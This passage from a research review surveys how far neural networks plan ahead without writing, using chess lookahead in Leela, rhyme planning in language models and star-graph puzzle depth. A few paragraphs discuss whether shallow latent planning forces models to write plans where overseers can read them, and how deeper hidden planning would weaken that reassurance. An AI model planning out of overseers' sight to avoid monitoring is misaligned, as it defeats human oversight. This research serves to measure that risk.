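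The critic then ran a test that requires no access to activations. Besides its move probabilities, Leela outputs an estimate of its chances of winning. If it chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, that estimate should be high. The critic gave it 1,895 composed chess problems, each with exactly one winning move. Composers design such problems to defeat intuition, and the positions look unlike those from games. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. But in the mating problems it solved, its estimate was only about 40%, compared with about 30% in those it failed. The estimate did not depend on the length of the mate, and Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even though Leela had picked the move that forces mate.

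This is good evidence that Leela does not usually calculate such problems to the end, but weaker evidence about short look-ahead. A mate in five is nine plies long, beyond anything that Cruz detected, so a network that looked five plies ahead would not reach the mate either. The mates in two are the relevant problems, and Leela was no more confident about those. Jenner argues that the problems are so hard that Leela found many of the correct first moves by luck. His own data set leaves out moves that a weak network can find for this reason. The part of Leela that estimates winning chances may also lack information that the move-choosing part uses, because it first reduces the activations at each square from 768 numbers to 32. Jenner accepts that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, but he does not accept that the test rules out a larger role.

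Another chess network also gave mixed results in unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examined a transformer trained only to imitate recorded play. It followed the rules in positions very unlike its training data and often found sensible moves. But it only partly adapted its strategy to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and did worse there than programs that search explicitly. The network therefore probably did not rely entirely on memorised patterns, but it probably lacked a general search procedure too.

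The critic's case is therefore strong against the idea that Leela has a general search procedure it can apply to any position, but much weaker against look-ahead as Jenner and colleagues define it. A multi-move pattern meets their definition if it contains a representation of the rook's later move to h4 and that representation changes whether Leela plays the knight to g6 now, regardless of how Leela learned the pattern.

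## Do language models plan towards words they have not yet written?

A language model writes one token at a time, and most text doesn't require it to plan further ahead. Rhyme is an exception because the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used rhyme to build a test that most later studies of latent planning have adapted. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

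Claude could have chosen "rabbit" at the line break and written a line that leads up to it, or written any line that made sense and looked for a rhyme only at the last word. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues approximated part of the network with 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one concept, and traced which of them contributed to "rabbit". Some of the important features were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

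When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the ending too. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits "green" into the line but doesn't rhyme with "light".

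Adding a word shows how the model uses an inserted plan, but not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the rest, or it may have planned them in ways the features did not capture. They present the couplet as an existence proof of planning, much as Jenner and colleagues did with chess.

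### What a planned word has to do

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions for latent planning on this example. In *forward planning*, a representation causes the model to write a particular word at least two tokens later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit.

Only backward planning is relevant to the used horizon, because it is the only kind in which a future word affects the present choice. In Claude's couplet, Lindsey and colleagues traced the influence of "rabbit" on the word "like", which comes three words earlier. Three words is a firmer lower bound on the used horizon than the distance from the line break. The researchers also saw whole lines change, but they resampled those lines, and a model can write a different line by chance.

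### Present at the line break, but rarely used there

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Ma and Rui looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families.

Ma and Rui's probes could predict a coming rhyme about eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, their probes did no better at that distance than predictions based on word frequencies. For the rhyme data, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. They trained the probes on 1,000 of these couplets and tested them on the other 200.

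If a model only accumulated context, the rhyme should be about as readable from the first token of the new line as from the line break before it. In the largest models, it was clearly less readable from the first token. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion parameters showed no reliable gap between the two positions, but the largest model in each family showed one. Gemma-3 models showed a gap at every size, rising from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

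A probe can predict the rhyme at the line break even if the model has not yet begun to plan the second line. Suppose the first line ends in "fright". Attention heads at the line break copy information from nearby words, including how "fright" sounds. A probe trained on a thousand couplets can learn that the next line will then probably end in "night" or "light", and one of Ma and Rui's scores requires only that the right word be among the probe's top five guesses.

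Such an explanation doesn't rule out planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model may encode relations that hold in the task and also compute their consequences as it runs. For couplets, the natural baseline is a predictor that sees only the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui instead compared positions in the text, and used activation patching to test whether the model relies on the information encoded at the line break.

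The experiment used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model continued the "fright" line, its activations at the line break, in one layer, were replaced ("patched") with those from the "fear" line, to measure how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The same test was run at the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, with the peak at layer 33. Patching the last word worked well in early layers and stopped working around layer 30, as patching the line break became effective. No other model showed this shift from the last word to the line break.

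The next table shows how often the rhyme changed when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at once.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the rhyme from the activations at the line break, but replacing all of those activations almost never changes the rhyme. The models get the rhyme sound from the earlier word "fright" instead.

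The sample was small, with five pairs of lines and 20 completions for each, and the 95% confidence interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. But the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far larger than this uncertainty, and the same pattern appeared when Ma and Rui steered the models between ten rhyme sounds by adding a vector to the models' activations. To check that the effect was not just the result of damaging the activations, they also overwrote the last word's activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. This almost never produced the target rhyme.

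Even for Gemma-3-27B, this is evidence only of forward planning, because Ma and Rui measured how the line ended but not whether the earlier words changed to suit that ending.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between what models encode and what they use when continuing stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model would choose. The probes did well on some models, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal, and most kept the original one. However, the model still had access to the rest of the prompt, so it could have used that to choose the original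 animal again.

### Five heads that do nothing alone

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They patched the heads in layers 27 to 45 one at a time, and none had a measurable effect. This result does not rule out that attention heads carry the rhyme.

Ma and Rui then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word of the first line, and patched the top ones together. Patching the top one, two or three still had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected the rhyme in 46% of completions.

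Path patching, a stricter method, isolates one route through the network. The researchers ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations replaced, recorded each head's output at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into a normal run. Patching the five heads this way redirected the rhyme in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by overwriting everything at the line break in the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

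This is probably because the heads carry much the same information. If one head delivers the sound of "fear" while the other four still deliver the sound of "fright", the original sound prevails. Adding up the five separate effects would therefore predict no effect, but the joint effect was more than half. Editing more heads did not increase the effect, which fell to 32% with 15 heads. Ma and Rui found the right group because they had a good guess about what the heads attend to. Without that guess, they would have had billions of possible groups of five to choose from.

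### From "accountant" back to "an"

Backward planning is easier to demonstrate over a short distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Their 458 examples covered professions and everyday objects. Most need "a", so a model that never looks ahead can do quite well by always writing "a", as the two smallest models did. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

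Features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. Neither edit did much in the "a" cases, where the model's default is already right.

The "accountant" features favour "an" largely through other features that affect the choice of article, and not just by directly raising the score for a word that often occurs with "accountant". When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that only this direct effect remained, editing the "accountant" features had much less effect. The larger models also plan in a second task, where a model has to work out how many dogs are left and then write "there is 1 dog" or "there are 3 dogs". This result addresses the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and therefore plans nothing,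 since "is 1 dog" is not plausibly a single word.

Smaller models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, so they lacked the ability to use the answer one word early, when choosing the verb. A Spanish version, with "el" and "la", worked less well because the models had few features for the planned nouns. Where the experiment worked, it gives good evidence of backward planning, with a horizon of two tokens.

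The same models showed much less planning when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for that line's rhyme sound and strengthened the features for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is reasonable evidence of forward planning. The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and in the two largest models it changed them more than random sampling did.

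However, those words did not clearly prepare for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then had the model fill it in while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to suit that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after it, but it did so about equally often for both lines. The traced features suggest this is because the rhyme has little effect on how the models begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "almost at the end of a line" cause the models to retrieve the sound from the first line.

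In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while models continued simple children's stories. The larger models sometimes added a suitable lead-in, such as "in the", but only about 10% of even the largest model's outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

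### A second line without its first

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give a much more positive answer. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and call latent planning a universal mechanism that is present even in the smallest models.

For each of ten rhyme sounds, they used 85 first lines to compute an average activation. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added the vector

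v = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

at one token in one layer. At the last word of the first line, this worked in every model. Except in the poorest rhymers, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered ones produced the original. At the line break, it had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. On Gemma3 27B, the two studies therefore agree.

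The test for backward planning deletes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the same model fill in the missing word. Only the remaining words of the second line can then indicate the rhyme. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models restored the steered sound about as often.

One of their examples begins with a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma2 9B normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards the sound of "pain", it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain". Anyone who read only "enduring sun and" would probably guess "rain". But the preparation may begin just two words before the rhyme, so passing the test doesn't mean that the model planned the line from the start.

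The same method worked on questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, and the articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. In a question about losing four of seven keys, steering Gemma3 27B towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" for it instead, the model never answered "1". The steering vector therefore encoded the planned number as well as the verb.

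Steering towards a specific word worked less well than steering towards a sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, they could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models may often plan the sound of a rhyme without yet selecting the word, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to plan particular words.

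### Planning or improvising

Nainani and colleagues set the strictest test. They count a feature as a plan for a later word only if that word is among those the feature most promotes. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between it and the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output. They leave the case undecided if the word already appears in the prompt, because the model might only be attending to it there, or if the suppression turns the output into nonsense.

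Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test for planning. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Gemma therefore seems to have improvised the rhyme.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unlabeled. One of the planned tasks was sorting a list of pairs by their second element. The program needs a comma after the list's name, then an instruction containing the number 1. Features for this "1" were active eight tokens before the model wrote it, while it was choosing the comma. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never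 wrote the "1". A version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. This suggests the labels reflect a real difference, although the planned tasks may just have been harder.

Some of the longer planning distances are doubtful. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature counted as planning for a "2" in the formula is in the network's first layer, at the word "find", about 160 tokens before the formula begins. The network has done almost no computation at that point, so the feature more likely reflects a general association than a plan for this formula.

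### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Result on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a word at the line break change the ending and the words before it | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70 billion parameters | Activations at the line break redirect the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |
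| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion | An edit changes the rhyme, and the new line suits it better | Rhyme changes in larger models, but the line does not suit it better |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32 billion | Steering changes the rhyme, and the second line alone points to it | All models |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a feature for one word removes it and changes the tokens before it | None, in one couplet |

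Maar and colleagues disagree with Ma and Rui largely about whether interventions at the last word of the first line can show forward planning. Both groups could redirect the rhyme from that word in most or all of their models, but only Maar and colleagues count this as planning. Ma and Rui's stricter view seems right. Several of their successful patches at that word were in the first three layers, where replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as editing the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would respond the same way. The case for planning in small models therefore depends on the test with the deleted first line.

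A negative result at the line break is not evidence against planning either, since a model could attend to the last word of the first line at every step of the second. Gemma2 9B has two attention heads that attend to both the last word and the line break throughout the second line. Patching those two heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The line break matters most in Gemma3 27B, but that model still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to either the line break or the last word alone. It failed only when they blocked both.

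Maar and colleagues differ from Hanna and Ameisen mainly in their criterion, since both groups tested Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model filled in the last word. The model could therefore get the rhyme from the steering regardless of the words in between, which could hide a small amount of preparation. Deleting the first line makes the test more sensitive. Both results make sense if these models prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words, as the "in the night" features also suggest.

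Nainani and colleagues' criterion would miss a plan for a sound, because it requires a feature that promotes one particular word. Their conclusion about Gemma-2-2B also rests on a single couplet. The task matters too, because by the same criterion the model plans in some programs and improvises in others. Similarly, Qwen-3 14B plans backward for "an" but not clearly for rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases where failing to plan raises the training loss most.

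None of this explains why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Ma and Rui gave both models the same test, and the Llama model is more than twice as large. They leave open whether architecture or training causes the difference.

### Newer models

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot couplet experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model than Haiku. They trained one copy of the model to describe the model's activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. The description of the activations at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations,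 and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break.

With strong enough steering, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have its main effect in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the conversion back into activations may be imperfect. In any of these cases, the success rate would understate how much the model relies on its plan. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Claude may have seen it in training and recalled the ending. If so, the edit would still show that the activations at the line break influence the last word, but not that the model had worked out the rhyme itself.

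### Distance is not depth

A rhyme planned eight tokens ahead is only one planned word. None of the couplet studies tests whether one planned word depends on another, as a chess player's third planned move depends on the second.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a larger unit, the story event. They had four recent open models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, write 500 stories each, and had another model divide the stories into 23,355 events. Probes at the end of each event predicted which kinds of change later events would involve (within a character, between characters or in the outside world). For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline based only on how common each kind of change is. Compared with predictors trained on the text so far, they did better only for the next event. This more demanding comparison gives a lower bound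 of one event on the encoded horizon.

Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from changes between characters, and at high strengths the share of such events rose or fell as intended. The same method did not work in Gemma-4-31B, although probes had predicted that model's events best. The OLMo result is weak evidence of planning because they steered the model at every token, which may have changed each event as the model wrote it rather than a plan for later ones.

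Counting events keeps long sentences from inflating the horizon, but it doesn't count dependent decisions either. A model could predict a quarrel two events ahead without having planned anything that leads to it. To measure depth, a researcher would need a text in which one planned word or event determines another, and would have to show that changing the later one changes the earlier one.

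## Can puzzles of known depth measure the horizon from answers alone?

Graph puzzles can require a chain of dependent steps, which rhymes don't. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and a solver may have to follow one edge to find out which edge comes next. If a model picks the right first move in a puzzle that takes five such steps, and nothing simpler could have revealed that move, it has looked five steps ahead. The tester needs only the model's answers, so this method works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

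The argument holds only if no shortcut reveals the first move, the tester controls how many steps the puzzle requires, and the success rate of guessing is known. The model must also answer without writing out its steps, because otherwise it can solve a long puzzle by looking one step ahead at a time. This condition can be hard to enforce. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) told language models to reply with a single number, but excluded Qwen 2.5-7B from their prompting tests because it kept writing out its reasoning.

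Shortcuts are the most common problem. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may output "United States" without working through both steps (her birth year, then the host), simply because the country and the actress often appeared together in its training text. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in that text.

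### A star graph with three branches

Random labels avoid this problem, because no training text can link them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used them in a puzzle called the path-star graph, or star graph. Here is a small one. The model receives the edges in random order:

7–3, 4–5, 9–1, 8–0, 4–2, 1–6, 5–8, 4–9, 2–7.

The graph has node 4 in the middle and three branches of three steps each: 4–9–1–6, 4–2–7–3 and 4–5–8–0. The model must name the first node after 4 on the path to node 3, which is node 2.

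Nothing near the start reveals this. Nodes 9, 2 and 5 each have two edges, and their branches are equally long. The easiest method is to work back from the target, 3, to 7 and then to 2, which is next to the start. A model that stopped at 7 would still have to guess among the three first moves. If the target were 6 and the edges stayed the same, the answer would be 9.

With two-step branches, such as 4–2–3, the answer is the node listed beside the target, so a model can find 3 in the list and copy its neighbour without planning. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis therefore start at three steps.

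Each edge between the start and the target counts as one step. A solver working backwards needs one look-up fewer than the number of steps, because it can stop when it reaches a neighbour of the start. A seven-step puzzle requires six linked look-ups. The solver also follows only one path, so success is evidence of look-ahead but not of search.

### From accuracy to a pass mark

A guesser who picks a random neighbour of the start is right half the time with two branches, but only a tenth of the time with ten. To compare puzzles, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis convert accuracy into *skill*. If a is the accuracy and k the number of branches,

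skill = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

They then test a model at each depth on puzzles with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. They say the model has *latent planning capacity* at that depth if, for at least one of these branch numbers, a guesser would match its score less than once in 100,000 tests.

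OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came very close to this threshold on puzzles with six steps and ten branches. With instructions alone, its skill was 0.17. Its accuracy was therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.17, or about 25 right out of 100. The probability that a guesser gets at least n right is

P(n) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = n to 100 and C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i puzzles out of 100. For 25 right answers this is about 13 in a million, and for 26 it is about 4 in a million. The limit is 10 in a million, so GPT-5.4 failed by one puzzle. When the prompt included three solved examples, its skill rose to 0.36, or 42 right, and it passed easily.

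GPT-5.4 also failed with the other four branch numbers, so its official depth without examples is five steps. But pooling the results from all five branch numbers gives a more sensitive test than judging each separately. GPT-5.4's skills at six steps were 0.10, 0.20, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.17, which together amount to about 207 right answers out of 500. Guessing would give 138 on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. GPT-5.4 scored about seven standard deviations above that average, so it almost certainly solved some of the six-step puzzles by looking six steps ahead.

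The table gives its average skill at each depth, again without examples.

| Steps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The solved depth is three steps if the model must reach a skill of 0.9, four if it must reach 0.5, five under the official rule, and six if one pools the branch numbers and keeps the same strict limit. The pooled figure is the best of these as a lower bound on the planning horizon.

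The number of puzzles also affects the results. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave the open models 2,048 puzzles for each combination of depth and branch number, but gave OpenAI's models only 100 to save money. With ten branches, a model needs a skill of about 0.03 to pass the larger test and 0.178 to pass the smaller one. OpenAI's models therefore had to meet a stricter standard in the official figures.

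### Three, five, seven and eight steps

The smallest network that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested was a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on 100,000 puzzles, all with the same depth and number of branches, using only the correct first node as the training target. It learned three-step puzzles with up to five branches. At four steps it never beat chance, and neither did versions with up to 32 layers.

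They then fine-tuned existing language models on the same kind of puzzle, again one depth at a time. Qwen 2.5-7B learned three steps, Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B learned four, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned five. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, which reached seven steps with solved examples in the prompt.

The number of steps limited these models more than the size of the graph did. GPT-4o failed on a six-step puzzle with two branches and 13 nodes, but solved three-step puzzles with ten branches and 31 nodes.

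The deepest result came from testing models on longer puzzles than they had trained on. Qwen3-32B trained only on five-step puzzles but beat chance at eight steps, which no model trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis give eight as the overall maximum, but they also say GPT-4o succeeded up to four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine steps if that depth was five.

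Some of the failures look like bad luck in training. At five steps, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four and five branches but at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o was almost perfect with every number of branches except four. Neither depth nor breadth explains this pattern. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) also reports that success could seem random, so Frydenlund trained each model 11 times. GPT-4o had only 100 training puzzles per setting, and with more puzzles or more attempts it might have learned to solve deeper ones. Five steps is therefore a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve.

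Xu, Jettkant and Ruis draw a cautiously reassuring conclusion for AI safety. If models can plan only a few steps without writing, they will have to write down more complicated plans, which a human or another program can then read. How reassuring this is depends on whether the limit comes from what models can compute or from what this kind of training teaches them.

### Why an earlier study found no planning at all

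Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on star graphs, including the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and none did better than guessing. The networks found the right path 49% to 50% of the time with two branches and 19% to 20% of the time with five.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that requiring their networks to write the whole path spoiled the training. A network learning to predict the third node of a path is given the correct second node, so it only has to look up one edge. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. To confirm it, they gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first node. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

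Once a network has learned the cheat, only training it to predict the first node can still lead it to plan. The network gets no credit for a plan that is almost right, because every wrong sequence of operations ends at an arbitrary node. If it could try ten operations at each step and only one were right, one sequence in 1,000 would solve a three-step puzzle, and one in 100,000 would solve a five-step puzzle. This calculation may exaggerate the difficulty, because all the steps in a star graph use the same operation. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a network predisposed to repeat one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

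Frydenlund asked for only the first node, which makes the cheat impossible, and the networks still failed. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also asked for only the first node, so depth explains their success, rather than the format of the answer. The shortest branches that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four steps, and the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* also failed at four steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan had predicted that networks might learn shorter branches. The only real difference between the results is that some larger and newer language models learn four or five steps, which GPT-2 Large did not.

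Frydenlund's networks solved four-step puzzles in one format, with the question before the graph and each branch's edges kept together in order. All 11 training runs succeeded for every number of branches. But in this format the answer is always the same number of places before the target, so a network can copy it without tracing a path. When Frydenlund shuffled the edges to remove this shortcut, every run failed.

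The failure also depends on how networks are trained. Networks trained to predict one token at a time scored 50% on two-branch graphs in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) and about 20% on five-branch graphs in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026). Both studies got much better results from networks trained to predict several tokens together. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a network to predict its own next activations as well as the next token, and it solved every star graph they tried.

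Bachmann and Nagarajan had already found something similar. They hid the correct path during training, so that GPT-2 Large had to predict all of it from the graph alone. It then solved two-branch puzzles with nine steps 98.8% of the time. It had to work out the route before it could write the first node correctly. GPT-2 Large, released in 2019, therefore looked further ahead on these puzzles than GPT-5.4 did with examples, because its training suited the task better.

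### How a six-layer network looks twenty steps ahead

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) reports far greater depths with ordinary training on the next node. Its graphs have one-way edges and more varied shapes than stars, so it uses a more general definition of required depth. This is the length of the path to the target or of the longest separate path leading away from the start, whichever is shorter. If the right path has ten steps and every wrong one ends after three, a solver can find the right first move by elimination after three steps, so the required depth is three.

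In random graphs, this depth is usually only one or two. A network that trained on random graphs did badly on deeper puzzles, even at depths it had occasionally seen. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set in which every depth from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple cues didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these puzzles was almost perfect at every depth. (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite this result more cautiously, as at least 15 steps.)

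The network doesn't need a separate layer for each step because it processes the whole graph at once. For each node, it stores a record of the other nodes reachable from it. Suppose A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. At first, A's record contains only B, and C's contains only D. The next layer adds B's record to A's, which then includes C, and D's record to C's, which then includes E. The layer after that adds C's record to A's, which then includes D and E. The reach can double with every layer, from one step to two, then four, and so on. A theoretical analysis, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), finds the same doubling.

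To check that their networks work this way, Saparov and colleagues took 2,000 puzzles, changed individual attention weights, found which ones affected the answer, and traced what information each of these carried. The merging of records explained almost all of the answers they examined from the trained networks, and they did not find it in an untrained one. Combining this intervention with a behavioural test makes it much harder to argue that the network relied on a shortcut.

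However, the networks often merged smaller records than they could have, so their reach did not fully double. This may explain why a network trained on depths up to 12 could also solve puzzles 13 and 14 steps deep but none deeper. Training runs also succeeded less often as Saparov and colleagues increased the number of nodes in the graphs, and giving the network more parameters didn't help.

### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

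Xu, Jettkant and Ruis explain the difference between their results and those of Saparov and colleagues by distinguishing discovering a strategy from executing it. A network that trains only on five-step puzzles must discover the complete procedure before it gets any reward. If it trains on puzzles of mixed depths, it can learn a single look-up from the easiest ones, then combine two, then three. With ten operations to try at each step, it needs at most 50 attempts to find five steps one at a time, compared with up to 100,000 to find them all at once.

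The training mix is probably the main reason for the gap, but the studies differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues trained on thousands of times as many puzzles as *The Depth Ceiling* used for its small transformer. They also let every token use information from later tokens, which ordinary language models cannot do. The cleanest test of the training mix would be to train two identical networks on the same number of puzzles, one with a single depth and the other with mixed depths.

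Better evidence for the distinction comes from cases where the same network reaches different depths. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught their small transformer to write out the whole route from the target back to the start, then removed the written steps from its training examples one by one until it gave only the answer. This raised the depth it could solve from three steps to six, though only on puzzles with two branches. The language models they trained to write out the route solved twenty-step puzzles after about 20 parameter updates.

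| Network | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 (6 if the results are pooled) |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions only | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning at one depth | 5 |
| Small transformer | Final answers at one depth | 3 |
| Small transformer | Written steps, later removed | 6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Ordinary next-token training | None (4 was the shallowest tested) |
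| GPT-2 Large | Predicting the whole path without seeing it | 9 |

The depth a network can solve therefore depends on its size and on its training and prompting, which determine how much of its capacity it uses. A depth measured after training on puzzles of a single depth shows what that training can discover, and the same network may be able to look further ahead after different training. This weakens the reassurance about hidden planning. Ordinary training data mixes easy and hard problems, so it is more like the mixture Saparov and colleagues used than like thousands of puzzles of one depth.

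The scoring can also hide look-ahead. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested fine-tuned models beyond their training depth, many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, such as 7 instead of 2 in the small example above. The models had started to trace the route from the target but stopped too early. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. A model that always stopped one node short would get every puzzle wrong and, with five branches, have a skill of −0.25. By the official measure it would show no planning at that depth, even though it had followed all but one of the necessary links.

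### Newer models and longer chains of facts

The star-graph results don't describe the current frontier, because newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest recent measurement. It tested 15 open models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters with their written reasoning switched off.

In one test, the prompt contained a chain of facts about invented names, mixed with 16 other chains of the same form, and the model had to follow the right chain to its end. All the main models followed three links correctly at least 94% of the time. Kimi, the best of them, was right 99% of the time at three links, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. Picking the end of a random chain would be right about 6% of the time. Six links require as many look-ups as a seven-step star graph, so Kimi's result is close to GPT-5.4's.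 But the model doesn't have to choose a first move, so the test measures how many steps of reasoning it can do without writing, which limits planning but isn't the same as planning.

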